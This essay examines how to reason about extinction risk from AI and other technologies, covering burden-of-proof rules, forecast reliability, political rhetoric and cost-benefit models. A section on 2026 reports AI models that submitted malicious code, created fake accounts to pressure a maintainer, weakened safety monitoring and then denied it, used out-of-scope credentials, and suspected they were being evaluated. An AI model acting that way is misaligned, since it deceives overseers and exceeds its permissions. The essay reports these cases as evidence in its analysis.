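The post overstates its argument when it says that we should only rush ahead with technologies we know for certain won't cause human extinction. Taken literally, this is Manson's catastrophe principle, because nobody can be certain of that about anything. The author presumably means "know" in the everyday sense, since the post also dismisses the idea that malaria vaccines might produce giant mosquitoes. But the careless wording turns a reasonable point about a 10% risk into a rule under which probability doesn't matter.

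### Price's low bar

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues for a more careful rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed warnings about it as fearmongering. Price thinks the editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure.

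He compares them to the officials who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, and a NASA official replied that he was appalled by their advice. The shuttle exploded and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

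Under Price's rule, people who want to set aside a warning of extinction need a much better case than people who want to investigate it. The burden of proof is similarly unequal in criminal courts, which demand strong evidence from the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and in emergency rooms, which treat many false alarms as heart attacks because missing a real one is worse.

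This is hard to fault as a rule about attention, because the effort of investigating a danger is small compared with the harm it might prevent. But Price also suggests a level of acceptable risk, which is more doubtful. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he proposes that rate as a very crude upper limit for AI that could threaten the species. It isn't clear whether a "flight" would be a new model, a year of research or the whole development of AI. And passengers accept the risk of flying because they want to get somewhere, so a limit for AI ought to depend partly on what people would gain from it.

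Price considers whether his rule would forbid almost anything, as in Pascal's mugging. He answers that people should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. In Manson's terms, this adds a knowledge condition, which keeps the rule from turning into the catastrophe principle. It also makes the rule depend on the quality of the experts' evidence.

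### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that experts have very little basis for their estimates of extinction risk. They examine three ways to justify a probability.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting past cases, as car insurers do, but AI has never caused extinction or anything close to it. A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a theory. Astronomers estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike by combining records of small impacts with physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Forecasters of AI extinction are left with personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

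Those judgments vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade each other. These were their estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

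A forecaster's track record is little help in deciding whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the exact probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so badly exaggerates rare dangers. Telling them apart by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such figures. They argue that a democratic government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which a guess does not provide. They recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Andrew Lohn, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees that there is little empirical evidence. In *Beyond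 P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he recommends that policymakers use other tools for handling uncertainty alongside probabilities.

This is a good reason not to treat the difference between 10% and 20% as meaningful, but a much weaker reason to think the risk is small. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would mean about 30 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today. Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure may also be far too high, but it would have to be nearly four million times too high for the risk to be one in a billion, and showing that an estimate is unreliable does not show that it is wrong by that much.

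Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers pointed out that uncertainty about the risk applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about what would increase it. The reader added that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high.

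Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who would restrict others' freedom because of it. Both can be right, because a government needs much less evidence to order an investigation than to impose a ban. Most of the practical disagreement is about measures in between, such as compulsory testing.

### Incidents and tests in 2026

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, they thought there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind, but there is more now. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity test when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found no resulting harm. In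 October, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so.

Incidents like these make it harder to call loss of control purely hypothetical, because AI systems have deceived people and got around restrictions without anyone asking them to. But to cause extinction, a system would also have to keep power over people who were trying hard to stop it, and none of these systems came close to that.

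Suppose such incidents are twice as likely in a world where people will eventually lose control of AI as in one where they won't. By Bayes' rule, someone who had put the risk at 1% should now put it at about 2%, and someone who had put it at 10% should now put it at about 18%. Their estimates are still far apart, and they may also disagree about whether two is the right ratio.

Evidence can also lower the estimates. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. However, the UK institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes the drop less reassuring, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently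 at other times.

### Who benefits from the warnings

Another objection is that the warnings benefit the companies that make AI. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares these companies with the tobacco industry. In 1953, cigarette executives decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about enormous future dangers, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only their companies can manage the technology.

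In March 2023, Musk and other executives signed a call to pause training of new models, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a speech and praised the American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The timing suggests, but doesn't show, that talk of extinction led her to favour weaker rules. Kayser-Bril admits there may never have been a coordinated plan.

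Swoboda and colleagues examined the wider claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and found it largely unsupported. They argue that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the rise in AI investment, and that powerful industries usually play down their dangers. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, so the paper is not a neutral source either. But its conclusion fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about extinction did not consistently lower readers' concern about present harms.

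Hubinger's post provoked similar suspicion. Axios reports that some people took it for marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But a company can profit from a true warning, so its motives are a good reason to check its evidence, not to dismiss the warning.

### Catastrophes on the other side

People who want AI to advance faster also argue from catastrophic stakes. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that people will die if AI slows down at all, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The phrase resembles one of Dennett's conversation-stoppers, "But that would be murder." Calling these deaths murder also turns a question about the pace of research into a taboo trade-off, so anyone who asks for a delay seems willing to let people die.

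Without the word "murder", Andreessen's claim is one that people can weigh. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would cost 600,000 lives. If the delay also cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 8 million lives on average, and would be worth it on this crude count. If it cut the risk by only 0.001 points, it would save 80,000 and do more harm than good. (The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much it is worth spending to reduce such a risk.)

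President Donald Trump's argument is about losing to China. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reports his view that the United States cannot afford to lose the AI race, and that the only guardrails it needs are a smart president and the country itself. Saying the country "cannot afford to lose" treats defeat as something that can't be weighed against anything else. It would be more useful to estimate how much a particular safety rule would slow American companies, whether China would then overtake them, and what would follow if it did. For example, a rule that delayed each new model by a month might not change who is ahead.

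In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, the investor Peter Thiel suggested that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk until frightened people accepted a world government. He proposed that people who discuss existential risks should count a global totalitarian state among them.

The secular form of the worry is reasonable and close to Gardiner's warning about unchecked power. It applies better to a worldwide ban with strong enforcement than to a safety regulator in one country. But if the person asking for rules might be the Antichrist, the stakes of any rule are as high as they can get, and it becomes hard to discuss what an ordinary regulator would do.

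Claims like these put a possible catastrophe on each side of the debate, as in the situation Manson described, so people still have to compare probabilities and remedies.

### Calling the risk a hoax

People can also end a debate by denying that there is anything to discuss. On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote on social media, "I am the Hoax Buster", and dismissed the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he compared this idea to warnings about climate change. He also called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

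Someone who calls a risk a hoax treats it as impossible and accuses the people who warn about it of lying. New evidence makes no difference to this view, or to Schell's rule, which treats a small chance as a certainty. Doctorow, like Richards and colleagues, at least gave reasons that an opponent could answer.

Trump did not stick to this position. In October, he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, which is a condition people can argue about. But later that month, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any robust regulation.

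### How each side describes the future

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Andreessen promises abundance if governments stay out of the way. MIRI expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments halt its development. DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequality unless the communities it affects gain control over it. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, and they think this narrows the range of policies governments consider.

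Their criticism is partly unfair. A surgeon who tells a patient "you will die without this operation" also makes a forecast with one exception, and may be right. Such a forecast becomes a problem when the speaker has not considered alternatives. The study also used only one text for each camp, and manifestos are rarely a good place to look for second-best options. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they did not trace how these ideas reach policymakers.

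Academic writing on the subject has a similar weakness. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, found in a September 2024 search. Many described the stakes as the highest possible and gave numerical probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues think make the claims seem precise and authoritative. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics, and most assumed steady progress. The review supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the numbers, but it is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because AI has progressed very quickly since the search.

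When people on opposite sides have time to explain themselves, they mostly disagree about how the world works. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. They then identified the basic points on which optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk conflicted. About 40% of these points were claims about causes, 26% were forecasts, 19% concerned present facts, and only 11% concerned values.

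The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the risk of extinction from AI is overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody will ever be able to guarantee control of superhuman AI. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Values caused less conflict in this debate than one would expect if extinction worked mainly as a sacred value. The pessimists also gave slightly more premises for their conclusions than the optimists did, which one would not expect from people trying to cut an argument short. But guests on a long, friendly podcast have good reason to explain themselves, and people at a public hearing or on social media may behave differently.

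### The record in legislatures

Legislators have kept arguing about details. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 was full of warnings about catastrophe, and Bareis and colleagues call its framing distinctly alarmist. Newsom still objected that it could burden companies and hold back innovation, and that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The warnings did not stop him from raising these ordinary objections about cost and alternatives, or from acting on them.

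The same was true in Washington in 2026. During the panic that September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". By early December, members of Congress had put forward three other major proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on nearly everything else.

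Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when unintended behavior by their models harms third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

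None of the three bills had become law by early December, and nobody can tell from them whether talk of extinction helped or hurt their chances. That talk did not stop legislators from proposing different remedies, and they can now debate what each would cost, how much it would reduce the danger, and whether 18 months is too long to wait.

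## Putting a finite price on catastrophe

Some economists and philosophers propose that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to judge programmes against catastrophe, comparing the value of the expected deaths avoided with the programme's cost.

Suppose a programme would cut every American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. There are about 330 million Americans, and $10 million is a common round figure for a statistical life. The benefit is

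330,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 trillion.

If the programme costs $400 billion, it passes easily. The table shows what happens if it works less well.

| Cut in each person's risk | Expected deaths avoided | Benefit | Worth $400 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 330,000 | $3.3 trillion | Yes |
| 0.01 points | 33,000 | $330 billion | No |
| 0.0001 points | 330 | $3.3 billion | No |

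The catastrophe could be equally bad in every row, even the death of every American. The rows differ only in how much the programme changes the odds, and the programme breaks even when that change is about 0.012 points.

### From small risks to large ones

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. They look at what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. At $10 million a life, removing a risk of that size is worth about $1,000 a person. The sum above assumes that people would pay ten times as much to remove a risk ten times as large.

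The amount people would pay can't keep rising in proportion to the risk. At the same rate, removing a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million to each person, which most people don't have. For the whole country it would come to $330 trillion, more than ten times what the economy produces in a year. People who had already given up most of their income would value each remaining dollar more, so their payments would have to rise more slowly than the risk.

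The limit matters less for a cheap programme. A cost of $400 billion is about $1,200 a person, or $120 a year over a decade. Even if people would pay only $2,000, instead of $10,000, to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk, the programme would still pass a cost-benefit test.

Writers also disagree about whether the figure should be lower for very small risks. The judge Richard Posner used only $50,000 a life for the remote chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that a life is worth the same however likely it is to end, and uses $5 million instead. For six billion people, that raises the loss from $300 trillion to $30 quadrillion.

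Posner's figure may describe fairly well how people treat tiny risks, but it would be a poor rule for governments. If they used it, a programme that prevented 100 expected deaths from a remote danger would count for no more than one that prevented a single death on the roads.

### Shulman and Thornley's case for more spending

Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and rely mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next hundred years, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

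1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

This is about 1.85% a decade if spread evenly over the century. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

These inputs are open to dispute. If we replace Ord's 10% for AI with 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, the total falls from 17% to about 8%. Shulman and Thornley also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, mostly through famine, but scientists still disagree about how much smoke there would be to block the sun.

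The final calculation, though, depends on how much of the risk a government can remove, and at what price, rather than on the total risk. Shulman and Thornley list measures such as prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

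A cut of that size reduces each American's risk of death by only about 0.055 percentage points, because some people would survive the catastrophe. This prevents an expected 181,500 American deaths. Shulman and Thornley value each at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They assume the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, leaving $646 billion. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even ignoring benefits to later generations.

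They consider these assumptions cautious. With a cut of 0.5 points, a central value for a statistical life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. They conclude that the government is seriously underspending.

The weak point is the estimate of how much the programme would reduce the risk. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. No one can observe those worlds, however modest the figure sounds. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If the true cut were a thousand times smaller than they assume, the benefit would be $646 million and the programme would waste nearly all its money.

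Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't need guesses about extinction. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. An opponent would have to argue that the measures would prevent fewer than one in five such pandemics, or that the $16 trillion estimate is far too high.

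### Why they leave out the distant future

Many people who worry about extinction are *longtermists*, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future. A well-known longtermist argument is that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives.

Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify too much spending by a democratic government. Suppose 10 trillion people might live in the future, and that each counts as much as someone alive today. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10,000 lives on average, worth $100 billion at $10 million each. If only the 330 million Americans alive today count, the same cut is worth $3.3 million.

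A government that accepted the larger figure would have reason to make severe sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies or to pay researchers to abandon any technology that seemed slightly dangerous. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would reject such a government, and that longtermists also have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

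Someone can think extinction is especially bad because of the future generations it would prevent, without thinking that it outweighs everything else. But a government that accepts this still needs to know how much extra to spend on preventing extinction, and cost-benefit analysis at least produces a figure.

Shulman and Thornley also count what people alive today would pay to protect the future. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

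They expect this compromise to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strictly longtermist policy would. The best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then ends civilisation, making the overall risk 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the chance of an outbreak would cut the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points. Early detection that then halved the chance of an outbreak ending civilisation would cut it by only another 0.25. The example shows why returns fall, but not that they fall steeply enough to justify "almost as much".

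### Jones's model of spending on AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled AI alone in more detail in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones was struck that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

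In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years. AI then either kills everyone or doesn't, and the survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. Without any spending, the risk is 1%. Half of that is beyond anyone's power to remove, and each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves what remains of the other half. After *n* years' worth of GDP, the risk is therefore

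0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ⁿ.

One year's GDP lowers it from 1% to 0.75%. If *s* is the share of income that people should spend on safety, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With numbers that Jones considers low, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend nearly 2% of GDP. Solving the full model gives 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how that percentage changes when one input changes.

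| Input | Baseline | Alternative | Best yearly spending under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| Risk without spending | 1% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 20 | 10.2% |
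| Weight on future people | None | As many as are alive now | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend is zero if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he chose. The average result was 8.1% of GDP. About a third of the runs gave zero and 65% gave at least 1%. Even 10 million runs contain no information about AI beyond the ranges themselves. When Jones raised the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

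Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly how much should be spent, but that it was far more than current spending. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, said the inputs were hugely uncertain but defended trying to estimate the amount, arguing that a lack of data is no reason to abandon an important problem. His defense is fair as long as people who quote 8.1% also quote the ranges.

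### Checking the headline figure

A more basic problem with the baseline result is that the spending costs more than the reduction in risk is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000 a person, by Jones's opening calculation.

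The cause seems to be that the formula compares the benefit with one year's sacrifice, although people make that sacrifice for ten years. If all ten years count, the baseline no longer justifies any spending, because even the first dollar, which does the most good, would return only about 40 cents.

Spending on AI safety could still be worthwhile. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the first dollar would return about $2. But the case for spending then depends much more on the size of the risk than the published results suggest.

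Jones also makes a smaller claim that holds up better. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, which is worth paying if it cuts the risk by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. On Jones's baseline curve, $1 trillion cuts the risk by only about 0.01 points, but at the rate Shulman and Thornley assume for their three dangers together, it cuts the risk by 0.25 points. The first trillion dollars may well do more good than a smooth curve implies, because hardly anyone has tried the cheapest measures yet. Still, the two estimates differ more than twentyfold, which shows how little anyone knows about what safety spending achieves.

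*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, estimates that even if the risk from AI is about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is colossal. But their figure is a price for removing the danger completely, which nobody is offering to do. To show that people are spending too little, they would also need to know how much an additional dollar of spending reduces the risk.

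Similar calculations can also favour taking the risk. In a 2024 paper that he summarises in the slides, Jones imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. People with little aversion to risk would accept a 33% chance of extinction. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, because extra consumption adds little to a life that is already comfortable. But if the AI also cured enough diseases to halve death rates, some of the more cautious people would accept about 25%.

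This follows because people in that model care only about their own chance of dying, and death from AI is no worse for them than death from cancer. They ignore the cancellation of all future generations, which Schell counted as a separate loss. Leaving out future people makes a case for safety spending more convincing, since the case succeeds without them, but in an argument for gambling with extinction it omits a large part of what could be lost.

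### Several catastrophes at once

Each calculation so far covers one programme at a time. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show that this approach can give the wrong answer when the programmes are large. Even if averting each of several dangers would be worth the cost on its own, a government could make people worse off by averting them all.

In a version of their simplest example, a pandemic and a war will each halve consumption at some future date unless the government prevents it. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. Welfare at each date is −1/C, the formula Weitzman used, where C is consumption. Today's consumption starts at 1.

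| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent only the pandemic | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would give up to 40% of their consumption to prevent the pandemic, and the same to prevent the war, so each policy looks worthwhile if it costs 35%. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%, because paying to stop the pandemic leaves them poorer and makes further sacrifices hurt more. Stopping the war is then worth 33% of what they have left, which is less than the 35% it costs.

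The only general way to find the best set of policies is to compare every combination. Starting with the best single policy and adding others as long as they help can miss the best set. In Martin and Pindyck's example, preventing a war is worth 50% of consumption and costs a third, while preventing either a plague or a flood is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. A government that could prevent only one should prevent the war. Yet the best plan overall is to prevent the plague and the flood but not the war, and a government that started with the war would never reach that plan.

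Small programmes cause the same trouble if there are enough of them. Suppose preventing each of many identical disasters is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Under the welfare formula above, a government should prevent only about 17 of them, and fewer if people are more averse to risk.

Martin and Pindyck also tried their method on seven real dangers, using numbers they describe as speculative. At one level of risk aversion, the best plan was to prevent all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. At a higher level, the best plan included preventing the climate catastrophe but left out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. A modest change in one assumption reversed the advice on both the climate and bioterrorism, so these results don't justify neglecting either.

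Martin and Pindyck's model treats a catastrophe as a permanent fall in consumption that society survives, so it doesn't describe extinction. It also requires the worst outcomes to be rare enough to keep the expected loss finite, the point on which Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed. Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into lost consumption by counting the death of a given share of the population as at least five times as bad as losing that share of consumption. Their later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019), includes deaths more directly and finds that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption.

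How much this matters depends on the size of the programmes. Shulman and Thornley's list would cost about $40 billion a year, or 0.13% of GDP, which is too little to change what other policies are worth. Jones's baseline for AI risk is far larger, at 15.8% of GDP. A government that spent that share on each of AI risk, pandemics and nuclear war would use nearly half of GDP to prevent three catastrophes, and could not sensibly approve each budget without considering the other two.

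## Decision rules for when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A government that budgets for catastrophes relies on estimates of the risk, and those estimates can be wrong. A danger that scientists put at one in a billion will usually look too small to spend money on, but when a risk is this small, the chance that the scientists made a mistake can matter more than the number they report.

### Mistakes in the safety argument

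Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster would then also be 1 in 1,000. The total is

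10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The same correction would barely change an estimate of 10%.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even good scientists sometimes leave out something important. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the bomb's designers at Los Alamos understood the relevant physics but omitted one reaction from their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

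An uncertain risk could also be lower than reported, but when the reported probability is one in a billion, almost any other probability would be higher.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If the reader had put it at one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would have been about two in a billion. Most mistakes in an argument that something is safe do not mean that it is dangerous. The formula is therefore better for showing that a tiny reported risk is unreliable than for estimating the actual risk.

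It also doesn't imply that people should be afraid of everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out.

### The dispute over particle colliders

Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars. A key analysis in the collider's safety report put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. But the analysis took about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk.

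In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Correcting the flaw did not make the collider look more dangerous, as they still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

People then worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, run by the European laboratory CERN, might create black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that got stuck in the Earth and did no harm. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, the survival of very dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly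 to matter.

Relying on several arguments is much safer than relying on one, provided they don't share a mistake. If three arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million.

Ord and colleagues still thought CERN needed to do more before going ahead. Suppose people would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

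CERN went ahead with the Large Hadron Collider, and the Earth survived. This is almost no evidence about who was right, because we would expect to survive whether the risk was 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁴⁰.

The judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to such experiments. His minimum estimate for the cost of extinction was $600 trillion (Phillips-Robins, *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, 2022). The table shows what that estimate implies for different levels of risk.

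| Yearly chance of disaster | Where the figure comes from | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | Tegmark and Bostrom's upper limit | $600 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁹ | The earlier upper limit | $1.2 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | A reported 10⁻⁹, after allowing for a flaw | $600 million |

A major experiment could easily be worth $1.2 million a year, but $600 million is much harder to justify. The decision therefore depends mainly on how far to trust the safety argument, which historians of science and statisticians can help to judge, as well as physicists.

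### Choosing the best worst case

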